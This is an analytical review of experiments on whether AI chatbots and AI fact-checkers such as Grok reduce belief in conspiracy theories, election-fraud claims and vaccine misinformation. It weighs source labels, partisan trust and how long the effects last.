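In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Both groups were really talking to GPT-4o, which argued against their belief for two rounds. In half of the conversations, the researchers told GPT-4o to write more like a human. Of the 955 participants, 506 named a conspiracy theory and 449 named another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim.

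Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. The experiment had no untreated group, so regression to the mean may explain part of these falls, but it should not affect the comparison between labels.

The study's weak point is that people may not have believed the label. The word "expert" does not explicitly mean a human. When the researchers asked about the conversation afterwards, 45% of the people in the expert group described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people also dropped out of the expert group (47.5%) than the AI group (42.7%). The result held when the researchers assumed that the missing people had not changed their minds, but with nearly half the participants missing,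 they could have missed a moderate difference between the labels.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that a chatbot reduced belief more when it was labelled as human than when it was labelled as AI, the opposite of what they expected. They recruited people in the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. They presented the chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4, to some participants as an AI and to others as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, adding delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make the human label convincing. Belief fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and by 12.9 with the human label, while the control group's belief rose by 0.8. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI.

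The size of this difference is doubtful because the researchers excluded 87 people who had seen through the human label and kept 182 who had not. People who notice a deception may be more sceptical in general. If none of the 87 had changed their minds, the average fall with the human label would have been 8.8 points, only 1.7 more than with the AI label. If the 87 had changed their minds as much as the AI group, the gap would have been about 4 points. Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result may also differ from that of Boissin and colleagues because health may be a more personal subject than most conspiracy theories, and because people may have become warier of AI in the meantime.

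Other experiments also give little support to the idea that an AI label makes a message more persuasive. In *Artificial Influence?*, 1,690 Americans with false or unsupported beliefs talked to the same chatbot, which was presented as a human expert, ChatGPT or a layperson. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, the conversations made people less certain whichever label they saw, except about some beliefs common among Republicans on the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. Boissin and colleagues describe the study as finding that the human expert label was the most persuasive, which is compatible with that account. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports no significant difference in persuasiveness between political messages credited to an AI, a human policy expert or nobody.

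Trust in AI seems to matter somewhat. Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 participants who had rated their general trust in AI technologies like ChatGPT from 1 to 7. Each extra point of trust was associated with a reduction in belief that was 2.1 points larger. The dialogue reduced belief by 10.7 points among people one standard deviation below average in trust, 14.1 points among those at the average, and 17.4 points among those one standard deviation above it.

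This does not prove that trust causes the difference, because the researchers did not assign trust at random and people who trust AI may differ in other ways. In the newest experiment alone, the relationship was weaker and the data slightly favoured no relationship. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides more direct evidence from politics. It found that warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28%. A credible source may therefore make the same arguments more persuasive, but people who distrust AI still respond to them.

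### What a human debunker could copy

The best-supported explanation is that the content of the arguments changes people's minds. Conversation and trust in the source probably contribute, and little evidence still suggests that the change comes from how belief is measured. Deference to AI cannot be the main cause if people respond at least as strongly when they think they are talking to a human.

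None of these experiments on false beliefs compared the chatbot with a human debunker, so they don't show whether a human could do as well. An AI wrote every message, and the experiments changed what participants thought about the messenger. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that a human with the same knowledge could probably have achieved a similar reduction in belief, but that gathering so much information during a conversation would be extremely difficult.

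The results suggest some ways for a human to make debunking easier. Since a single tailored message kept most of the effect, a debunker could ask for someone's reasons, take a few days to find good answers, and reply in writing, perhaps with an AI's help finding evidence. The reply need not be long, because the shortened AI replies averaged about 200 words each. Debunkers probably do not need to hide that they want to persuade. Asking questions may help people notice their own doubts, but it seems a poor substitute for answering their reasons.

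Warmth may still matter more outside an experiment. The participants were paid to read what the AI wrote, but someone trying to talk a brother or a friend out of a conspiracy theory first has to get them to listen. These experiments cannot show how much patience and goodwill that takes.

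## Who asks an AI for a correction, and do party and distrust of AI blunt it?

In the conspiracy experiments, researchers built the chatbots and described them as neutral. People who use AI on social media often know more about the company that made it. Elon Musk's company xAI built Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and Grok has a reputation for conservative answers. A Democrat might therefore dismiss a correction from Grok before reading it, just as a Republican might dismiss one from a chatbot that quotes the Guardian.

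### Fact-checkers with a political slant

He and colleagues tested this with two fact-checking chatbots that ran on GPT-5.1 and could search the web. The left bot could search only left-leaning news sites and was instructed to express a left-leaning ideology. The right bot had equivalent right-leaning sites and instructions. Both had to begin with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable and cite at least three sources, including a fact-checking organisation such as Snopes where possible.

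In the first study, 412 American adults rated how much they trusted eight recent political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then discussed four of the headlines with a left-leaning bot and four with a right-leaning one, in random order, and rated each headline again after at least one exchange. The researchers did not call the bots liberal or conservative, but they showed participants some of the outlets each one used, such as Mother Jones for the left-leaning bot and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. In the second study, 293 people chose one of the bots and used it for all eight headlines.

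| Average change in trust | Bot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | False (correct) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headlines | True (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False headlines | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| True headlines | True (correct) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headlines | False (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True headlines | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |

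Trust in false headlines fell by about as much whether participants thought the bot's politics were close to their own or far from them. The bot's politics mattered only for true headlines in the first study, mainly those that would help the party a participant opposed. For a headline four steps from the participant's own position on a seven-point political scale, each extra step between participant and bot reduced the gain in trust by about 0.1 points (0.099 − 4 × 0.051), which is small compared with the average gain of 0.93 points.

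People also followed the bots when the bots were wrong. When a bot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by as much as it rose when a bot called it true. The bots probably made their mistakes on harder headlines, so these numbers do not show what would happen if a bot got an easy headline wrong.

The slant affected the bots' sources and tone more than their verdicts. The left bot labelled 88% to 91% of headlines correctly and the right bot 80% to 91%, partly because both used the same fact-checkers. Participants could therefore get a sound answer from a bot whose politics they disagreed with. Their ratings of how far they stood from a like-minded bot and from an opposing one overlapped considerably, so many may not have noticed the slant strongly.

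The design also lacked a group that rated the headlines twice without a bot, and used each person's first rating as the control. A wish to agree with the bot could explain why trust in true headlines rose after one verdict and fell after the other, though regression to the mean cannot. The researchers took the second rating immediately after the chat and report no later survey, so the experiments did not test whether the changes in trust lasted.

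When people could choose a bot, most liberals and conservatives chose one on their own side. In the second study, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates chose the left bot, and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right one. On average, trust changed slightly more after correct verdicts than in the first study, although the two studies sampled different people.

### Republicans who think fraud decided 2020

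The belief that fraud decided the 2020 election is harder to give up than belief in headlines from the past few months. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested AI dialogues on 1,802 Republicans who believed the fraud claim. The participants came from Lucid and took part before the 2024 election. Their average age was 56, and 87% had voted for Trump in 2020.

Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that fraud had changed the result. They then explained their view, and an AI summarised it as a claim, which they also rated. In the information-tailored dialogue, GPT-4 Turbo argued against the belief using the participant's own reasoning. The values-tailored dialogue added a summary of the participant's values, and the AI had to fit its arguments to those values without revealing that it had seen them.

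The first experiment compared these dialogues with a bare statement, in which the AI said the belief was false but could not use evidence or reasoning. The second compared the information-tailored dialogue and the bare statement with a chat about whether cats or dogs make better companions.

| Treatment | Compared with | Extra fall in belief that fraud changed the result, in points | Extra fall in belief in the participant's own claim, in points |
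|---|---|---|---|
| Information-tailored, first experiment | Bare statement | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Values-tailored, first experiment | Bare statement | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Information-tailored, second experiment | Chat about pets | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Bare statement, second experiment | Chat about pets | 2.3 | −0.2 |

The information-tailored effects are statistically significant in both experiments, while the bare statement's effects are not distinguishable from zero. The values-tailored dialogue's effect on the main question is significant only before adjustment for multiple comparisons, and its effect on the participant's own claim is not significant even before adjustment.

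The paper's abstract gives a more favorable account, in which both kinds of dialogue reduced confidence compared with the control dialogue and the bare statement. But the researchers never compared the values-tailored version with the control, a chat about pets. They found no significant difference between the two tailored versions, so appealing to values did not detectably help. It may have hurt a little, but the experiment was too small to tell.

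In the supplement, Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the effect did not depend on how strongly people believed at the start, although the abstract says that those with the strongest initial belief changed the most. The only significant interaction for the information-tailored dialogue showed smaller falls in belief among stronger believers. Overall, the people the researchers call die-hards changed about as much as other believers. Their belief in their own claim fell by 6.2 points in the first experiment, against 2.8 for everyone else, and by 2.9 points in the second, against 5.2 for everyone else.

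None of them moved far. An effect of about 3.6 points is a third of the 10.6 points that Costello and colleagues found for the same belief in 2024, and of the immediate gain from the long online course for Republicans. Inattentive respondents probably don't explain the smaller effect, since an earlier experiment through Lucid found 11 points for conspiracy theories in general. The effect may be smaller because Hopkins and colleagues asked everyone about the election, whereas participants in the 2024 study could pick any theory to discuss. The claim may also have been harder to give up while Trump was campaigning again. The experiments test neither explanation.

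The dialogues had no detectable effect on whether people expected a fair count in 2024 or on whether they intended to vote. Belief in illegal voting in general fell slightly in the first experiment but did not fall reliably in the second. Hopkins and colleagues measured everything just before and just after the conversation, so nobody knows whether the 3.6-point effect lasted.

In the first experiment, 15.1% of people assigned to the information-tailored chat dropped out, compared with 6.9% of those assigned to the bare statement in the same chat window. When the researchers gave a similar treatment on an ordinary survey page, 5.8% dropped out and the effect was about the same. Counting everyone who dropped out as unpersuaded hardly changed the results, but the pattern suggests an argument with a chatbot about the election puts off some of the people it is meant for.

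Other work on Republicans is mixed. *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, a University of Maryland thesis, reports no discernible change in most participants' views. Its author attributes this to moral conviction and partisan identity, but also found that the AI strayed from its instructions and made unsupported claims, so the treatment may have been poor. The LSE USAPP blog (2025) describes an experiment that showed 1,450 Republicans simulated posts endorsing Trump's statements, most of them false. Its author suggests that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement, which is a different outcome from belief.

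### "@grok is this true?"

In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the AI, whereas users on X choose to consult it by tagging Grok or Perplexity, an AI search service, in a reply to a post. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for a fact-check between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Other versions of their paper give somewhat different totals, the lowest being about 1.4 million.

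On X, Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for fact-checks, and Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity. Users of both parties more often questioned posts by Republicans, and both bots more often rated those posts inaccurate. Liberals are not the only people who want AI corrections. Although visitors to debunkbot.com leaned heavily Democratic, many Republicans on X request fact-checks from Grok, which they seem to find congenial.

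The drawback is that the two parties may get different answers. When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called the claim true and the other called it false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. A September 2026 version of the paper, which Wack and Warren (2026) cite in *Fact-check?*, uses 188 posts and finds a smaller gap, with Grok-3 at 57.9% and the fact-checkers at 59.3%. So Grok agrees with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker does, but this is limited reassurance because the fact-checkers disagree so often.

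Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when told it came from Grok, but not when told it came from Perplexity.

The participants in He and colleagues' study, by contrast, barely cared about their bots' politics. Those bots were new and unknown, so participants could judge them only by their sources and answers, whereas Grok comes with Musk's reputation. Party seems to matter when it affects what people think of the messenger in advance, which fits the experiment in which a warning about ChatGPT's bias made its arguments less persuasive. A company could therefore lose half its audience through its public image even if its chatbot's answers were sound.

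### What people ask about, and who sees the answer

Someone who asks "is this true?" already has a doubt. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 such requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% of the questioned posts true. Much of the demand is therefore for confirmation of accurate claims that users doubt, and only about half of it could produce a correction, meaning a reply that the claim is false.

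Some requests are not sincere either. The researchers used a Claude model to sort the requests, and it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users tag the bot only to mock whoever wrote the post, and they have no false belief about that post for Grok to correct.

Most people also ask rarely. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges from the first three months after Grok joined X, and found that 76.8% of users had called on it only once and fewer than 2% had done so five times or more. These figures include jokes and general questions, and requests to verify something made up only 17.8% of the total. Grok was also new to X at the time, so regular use may have grown since.

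Grok's answers are public, but the median reply had 44 views and no likes. Community Notes, the system in which X users write and rate notes on misleading posts, shows a note to everyone who sees the post, but only if enough raters with different views find it helpful. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's final sample, 84.4% had no note at all and 3.3% displayed one. Displayed notes typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, which usually answered within about a minute. The rules of Community Notes also prevent the display of notes that say a post is accurate, so of the two, only Grok can reassure someone who doubts a true post.

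Grok might complement the notes or replace them. According to the news site Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that requests for notes, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch, relative to the trend projected from the previous three months. Renault and colleagues saw a similar drop, but say that their paper gives no evidence that Grok caused it. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more questions to Grok were no more or less likely to receive a helpful note. Grok could still be reducing the number of notes, because contributors who felt that it had made their work pointless would stop writing notes on all posts, including those where nobody had tagged it.

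If Grok has partly replaced Community Notes, corrections now go mainly to people who already doubted the post and asked about it. People who believed it and scrolled on are less likely to see one.

### Bystanders and a second false claim

A public correction can still reach onlookers. *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections* (Tang, Burston and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such corrections work better from a bot or a human. The participants were 1,576 American parents whose children were not fully vaccinated. The study used a Reddit-style thread in which someone claimed that the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a cause of cervical cancer, raises the risk of multiple sclerosis and other autoimmune diseases. Some parents saw a correction from an account called "AI_checker", and others saw the same words from an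 ordinary user. The control group saw no thread.

On a five-point scale of accuracy about the first claim, the control group averaged 3.26, parents who saw the user's correction 3.34, and parents who saw the bot's 3.53. Only the bot's correction improved accuracy significantly over the control group. But the difference between bot and user was not significant, so the experiment does not show that bots correct people better than users do. Neither correction changed attitudes toward the vaccine.

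Threads rarely end with a correction, so in other versions a new user changed the subject, writing that even if the vaccine did not cause multiple sclerosis, children who were not having sex did not need it. The bot then repeated its first correction, the bot answered the new point, a human answered it, or nobody replied. None of these replies made a detectable difference to belief in either claim or to attitudes.

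Tang and colleagues conclude that beliefs became fixed once a second false claim appeared, but their averages suggest the first correction may have survived. In the four versions with a second claim, accuracy about the first claim ranged from 3.42 to 3.50, above the control group's 3.26 and not far below the 3.53 after a single bot correction. With about 220 parents in each group, a comparison of two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 points or more, a threshold larger than the bot's original effect.

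The second correction seems to have failed, since accuracy about the second claim was 3.60 when nobody replied and 3.58 when the bot answered it directly. That claim was partly a judgement about what children need, which is harder to refute than a claim about disease. The parents were also watching a prewritten argument between strangers, whereas in the AI dialogues on conspiracy theories, the AI replied to each participant's own objections as they raised them.

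Many onlookers also forget who made the correction. Only 46% to 60% of parents correctly recalled whether a bot or a person had written the first correction, and only 37% to 49% did so for the second. A label may do little to help or hurt a message if half of the readers don't register it.

### Choosing to follow a bot

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, let people decide whether to keep hearing from an AI. Between October and December 2024, 1,265 participants rated political statements on subjects such as immigration and inflation, and could change their ratings after seeing other participants' answers. The control group saw three of these answers, while the treated group saw two and a message from a bot that adapted its argument to the news sources and rhetorical style a model predicted they would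 prefer.

Then, in each of three rounds, participants saw six accounts, including the bot if they had one, and had to choose three to follow. Ratings moved towards the truth by 0.35 points on the five-point scale in the treated group and by 0.10 in the control group. The researchers had told the bot whether each statement was true, which a chatbot on a real platform would have to work out.

In the treated group, 70.2% followed the bot at least once, and 54.4% of those followed it in all three rounds. This means about 38% of the group followed it in all three rounds and 32% in one or two, for an average of between 49% and 60% per round. Proma and colleagues present these results as evidence that people seek the bot out, but that average is little or no higher than the 50% expected if people picked three of the six accounts at random. A more cautious conclusion is that some people liked the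 bot and kept following it, while three in ten never followed it.

The researchers also report that people with a bot chose human accounts with more accurate views. Part of this difference comes from their method, which left the most accurate followed account out of each person's score to make the groups comparable. For someone who followed the bot, the excluded account was usually the bot, so all of the human accounts still counted. For someone in the control group, it was the most accurate human account. The control group's remaining accounts would therefore look less accurate even if both groups had chosen people in the same way.

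Afterwards, 51% of treated participants said they had encountered a bot, as did 22% of the control group, which had no bot. Many of those who followed the bot therefore did so without recognizing it as one, so their choice does not reflect their attitude toward AI.

### Believers who would never open the chat

These results suggest that party and distrust weaken an AI correction without cancelling it. Trust in AI made a moderate difference in the conspiracy dialogues, but even people who distrusted it came away believing the conspiracy less. Those experiments included only paid survey-takers, so their results are a poor guide to how much a public debunking chatbot would reduce belief, because most believers may never use it.

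Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people believe a conspiracy theory. If 100 of them willingly asked an AI about it, their belief would fall by 15 points. The other 900 would not ask, but their belief would fall by 5 points if someone had them talk to the AI.

| What someone might measure (invented numbers) | Average fall |
|---|---|
| Effect on the 100 who would ask | 15 points |
| Effect in a paid experiment where half the sample are willing askers | 10 points |
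| Effect if all 1,000 had the conversation | 6 points |
| Effect on all 1,000 of making the chatbot available | 1.5 points |

The paid experiment accurately measures its participants, but random assignment does not make them similar to the believers who ignored the survey invitation. Researchers can reweight the sample to match the population on age, education or party, but not on willingness to argue with a chatbot, because nobody has measured that in the population.

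The experiments could also underestimate what a chatbot could do for the people it does not reach. Some people who never look for a correction may never have heard a good argument against their belief, and they might change their minds more than people who like to debate it. The result from He and colleagues mildly supports this, since the political distance that would discourage people from choosing a bot hardly reduced its effect once they had to use it.

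Reaching people is therefore a separate problem from persuading them. Even at debunkbot.com, most visitors left before finishing a conversation. Grok is closer to where people see false claims, but someone has to doubt a post before asking Grok about it. An AI could reply unprompted to people who post false claims, as "AI_checker" did in the HPV thread, though readers might resent that more than an answer they had asked for.

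None of these experiments offered believers a real choice between an AI correction and nothing. A better test would randomly invite some believers to use a chatbot, leave the others alone, and later survey everyone in both groups, including those who ignored the invitation. If one in ten invited believers accepted and their belief fell by 15 points, the groups would differ by only 1.5 points on average. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 15 points, detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 1,600 people in each group.

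## How much of the effect of an AI correction is left weeks later?

The best-known evidence that AI corrections last is the 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories, in which belief had hardly risen again two months later. Experiments on other subjects have mostly found that much of the effect disappears sooner.

*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) tests the same kind of dialogue on theories about Jews. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave voters AI-written material about fraud rumours just before the 2024 American election, then questioned them again after the result. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots with official leaflets about the HPV vaccine.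 *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments on climate scepticism, one by Czarnek and co-authors and the other by Hornsey and co-authors.

| Subject | Compared with | Delay | Immediate effect (points out of 100) | Share of effect left | Share of people who returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories of the participant's choice (2024) | Chat on an unrelated subject | 2 months | 16.8 | Nearly all | 68% |
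| Antisemitic conspiracy theories | Chat about working from home | 5 to 6 weeks | 13.1 | 49% | 73% |
| Election rumours | AI material on other voting topics | 1 to 3 weeks | 3.2 | 63% | 81% |
| Specific doubts about climate change (Czarnek) | Chat on an unrelated subject | 1 month | – | 36% | – |
| General climate scepticism (Hornsey) | Press release on a climate report | 2 weeks | – | None | – |
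| HPV vaccination, default chatbot | No message | 45 days | 12.1 | 31% | 64% |
| HPV vaccination, short-reply chatbot | No message | 45 days | 8.4 | 35% | 71% |
| HPV vaccination, official leaflet | No message | 45 days | 13.5 | 44% | 70% |

These percentages are only roughly comparable because the 49% comes from the regression on individual changes, whereas the figures for election rumours and HPV are the later gap between groups divided by the earlier one. The HPV trial measured parents' intention to vaccinate rather than a false belief. The summary by Remshard and colleagues gives no effect sizes or return rates for the two climate experiments.

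### Antisemitic theories after five weeks

In January 2025, Rabb and colleagues surveyed about 2,400 Americans, of whom 1,224 rated at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories above the midpoint of the scale, such as the claim that families like the Rothschilds manipulate world events. The researchers randomly assigned these believers to three groups. The first argued about the belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second chatted with it about working from home. The third also chatted with it about working from home, then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

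The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat and 9.3 points more than the chat with the warning. The warning also made the researchers' wishes fairly obvious, so a desire to please them probably explains little of the effect. The dialogue worked somewhat less well on the quarter of participants with the strongest antisemitic beliefs.

Between 35 and 44 days later, 896 people rated the same summary of their belief again. The treated group's average had dropped from 82.3 before the dialogue to 67.4 just after it, and was now 70.3. That means 80% of the drop remained, but in the regression only 49% of the effect persisted. Rabb and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the control group, whose ratings also fell over those weeks. If 49% of the 13.1-point effect remained, the control group's average would have fallen by 5 or 6 points without any correction.

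Regression to the mean could easily cause a fall of that size over five weeks, especially as the researchers had asked about the theory each person rated highest. About half is therefore the better estimate of the dialogue's own effect. The headline figure from 2024 was also a change in average ratings since the conversation, so the 80% may be the fairer figure to compare with it. By either measure, belief in antisemitic theories rebounded more.

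The effect on belief was also significant when the groups were compared directly at follow-up, and people returned at similar rates from all three groups. The evidence for a lasting change in attitudes is weaker. The dialogue did not change how favourably participants as a whole saw Jews, but among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view, it raised ratings by 7.3 points relative to the unrelated chat. An estimated 53% of this gain remained at follow-up in the regression, but the effect was not significant in the direct comparison. With so few people, a modest lasting effect could easily go undetected.

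### Rumours before and after an election

Linegar and colleagues tested prebunking, or refuting a false claim before people encounter it. Between 24 October and 4 November 2024, 5,432 registered voters received material written by GPT-4o about either non-citizens voting or errors in the voter rolls, such as dead people still being registered. About nine in ten discussed it with a chatbot that followed a script, and the rest read an article with the same content. The control group received similar material about making a plan to vote and the voting rights of convicted felons. Everyone then read two real published articles that spread the rumours.

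Reading those articles raised agreement with the rumours by about 0.19 points in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 10. In the treated group, agreement fell by 0.13 points, so the effect was 0.32. This is about a quarter of the effect in the antisemitism study once both are on the same scale. The effect was probably smaller partly because the sample included all kinds of voters rather than only believers. Democrats started at an average of 2.5, so their agreement had little room to fall.

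After the election, 4,385 people answered again, and the gap between the groups was 0.20 (95% interval about 0.05 to 0.35). Anything from a seventh of the original effect to all of it may therefore have remained. This is compatible with the usual decay of political fact-checks, which lose about half their effect in a week.

The material also raised confidence in the national vote count by 0.16 points, but after the election the effect was only 0.08 and not distinguishable from zero. Trump's victory had made Republicans far more confident in the count, a shift several times larger than the effect of the prebunking. An effect can therefore become undetectable because events change everybody's answers, even if nobody has forgotten the correction.

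Belief in rumours on the topic a participant's material had not covered fell by 0.48 points and was still 0.44 points lower after the election. This effect was larger and lasted better than the effect on the rumours the material did address. This may be because participants had just read articles promoting the rumours on their own topic but none promoting the others. The material may also have made people warier of election rumours in general. The researchers did not test these explanations separately.

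The chatbot did not clearly reduce belief in the rumours more than the article did. Only 624 people were assigned an article, so the experiment could have missed a small difference.

### Vaccines and climate change

Sehgal and colleagues recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children had not had the HPV vaccine, or who were unsure whether their children had. On average, parents put their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100. About a week later, some parents talked to a GPT-4o chatbot and others read their government's leaflet, in both cases for at least three minutes, while the rest received no message. The researchers told the chatbot each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. One version of the chatbot used the model's default style and wrote 821 words on average, while the other kept each message to three sentences and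 wrote 373.

The leaflet raised intentions by about as much as the default chatbot, and by 5.1 points more than the short-reply chatbot. Most of the fading happened in the first 15 days, when the effects fell to 6.1 points for the leaflet, 3.3 for the default chatbot and 3.8 for the short-reply chatbot. After 45 days, they were 5.9, 3.7 and 3.0 points, respectively.

The trial by Sehgal and colleagues suggests that neither chatbot did better than a leaflet at any point. It less clearly supports their conclusion that the leaflet's effect lasted and the chatbots' effects did not. At 45 days, only the leaflet's effect was statistically significant, but the default chatbot's effect narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.053). The leaflet's lead of 2 to 3 points over the chatbots could easily be due to chance, especially as the trial had fewer participants than planned.

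More than 30 parents in each chatbot group also started the session without finishing it, compared with 9 in the leaflet group. None of the treatments detectably increased the number of parents who reported having their child vaccinated within 45 days. A parent can accept that a vaccine is safe and still put off making an appointment, so the trial does not show how long a corrected belief about the vaccine would last.

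Sehgal and colleagues also describe an American trial in which a chatbot based on GPT-4 did better than an official brochure on the same vaccine. Parents in that trial spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, and the researchers measured their intentions only in the same session.

The two climate experiments had conflicting results. In the one by Czarnek and co-authors, conversations with ChatGPT reduced specific reservations about climate change, and about 36% of the effect remained a month later. Hornsey and co-authors reported that an effect on general scepticism had disappeared after two weeks. Their control group read a press release on a climate science report, which is a stricter comparison than an unrelated chat. General scepticism might also return more readily than a particular doubt that someone has seen answered. Because the experiments differ in both respects,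 it is unclear which difference matters.

Remshard and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,201 people who were already worried about the climate. A chatbot supplied with climate data helped them rank which personal actions cut emissions most, compared with no help, but its advantage over a web search was not statistically significant. The chatbot raised their intention to take high-impact actions more than the web search did. The experiment was a single session, so it doesn't show whether these effects last.

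### Political persuasion

Experiments on political persuasion are larger, but they measure attitudes and votes rather than false beliefs. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* and similar studies, the researchers tell the chatbot which side to argue for, and neither side has to be factually wrong.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue with British adults about political issues. In the first of their three experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. The immediate effect was about 10 points out of 100, judging from the reported gap between a conversation and a written message.

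Lin and colleagues found that a similar share, about a third, remained among American voters after more than a month, but the initial shifts were small. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump bot moved almost 4 points towards him, and Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris bot moved about 2.3 points towards her. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, takes the remaining third as evidence against the view that such shifts are too volatile to matter. It is fair evidence that the shifts can last, but a third of them is only about one point.

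Roughly a third of the effect remained after about a month in the HPV chatbot groups, in the climate experiment by Czarnek and co-authors, and in both political studies. These results may be similar partly by chance, because the researchers measured different outcomes in different ways. Still, for a topic nobody has tested yet, a third is probably a better guess than the near-total persistence found in 2024.

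### Why conspiracy dialogues might fade less

The effects of conspiracy dialogues seem to last longer than this, and much longer than those of short fact-checks. They may really be more durable, or the 2024 result may have been unusually favourable. Only one experiment has found almost no fading, and its closest successor found about half the effect gone after five weeks.

If the difference is real, the amount of evidence might explain it. Costello and colleagues showed that evidence and reasoning produce most of the immediate effect, but they compared beliefs just before and just after the conversation, so it is still conjecture that evidence also makes the effect last. In experiments without AI, more detailed refutations of myths did have longer-lasting effects. But political chatbots also persuade largely by supplying facts, and their effects shrank by about two thirds in a month. In the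 HPV trial, the default chatbot wrote more than twice as much as the short-reply one and had a larger effect at first, but after 45 days their effects were within a point of each other.

Answering each person's own reasons for a belief could also matter. In the antisemitism study, 112 participants discussed the Great Replacement, the theory that Jews are engineering the replacement of white Christians. About 60% of the claims supporting it came from only one participant each, so no standard article could answer them all.

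The HPV trial, a randomised test of tailoring with a follow-up, found that a standard leaflet kept at least as much of its effect as a chatbot with information about each parent's main objection. But parents' reasons for avoiding a vaccine may be more predictable than reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, which would make it easier for one leaflet to cover them. Nobody has compared the effects of a tailored dialogue and a good general article about the same conspiracy theory weeks later.

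Another possible explanation is that a conversation makes people reason actively, and that they hold on to conclusions they have worked out themselves. In new analyses of the 2024 data, Costello and colleagues found that the dialogue's effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase on a scale of open-minded thinking. But participants completed that scale about 12 days after the conversation, and the analysis covers only the initial change in their beliefs.

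A University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), has the longest follow-up, 18 weeks. Participants talked to a GPT-3.5 chatbot about free trade and legal markets for kidneys. Most of the attitude changes lasted a week, but after seven weeks only the arguments told as stories still had an effect. The combined change across all types of argument was still present at 18 weeks.

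People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, but how accurately they remembered the argument made no difference. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that attitude changes last when people reason carefully about the arguments. In research on corrected myths, by contrast, memory for the correction accounted for most of the variation in how far people returned to their earlier beliefs. Remembering particular facts may matter less for attitudes to a policy than for beliefs about whether a claim is true.

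Another possible explanation is that how long the effect lasts depends on the belief rather than the conversation. Old events such as the Kennedy assassination rarely come up again, while voters hear new arguments every day of a campaign. The election experiment is consistent with this, because belief in the rumours was fairly steady between surveys while confidence in the count changed with the result. But antisemitic theories are centuries old, and the effect on them still halved. Researchers could test this with existing data by checking whether effects fade faster on topics where the control group's ratings change most.

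### A year later, a reminder, a second conversation

No published experiment appears to have measured a belief a year after an AI correction. The longest follow-up on false beliefs in these studies was two months, in the 2024 experiment. In the HPV trial, the effects changed little between day 15 and day 45, so whatever survives the first two weeks might last much longer. But two follow-ups on vaccination intentions are not enough to predict the effect after a year.

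Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, criticise the field for treating persuasion as a short-term change in attitude. They argue that persuasion should also include longer-term outcomes, such as sustained changes in belief and in how people look for information.

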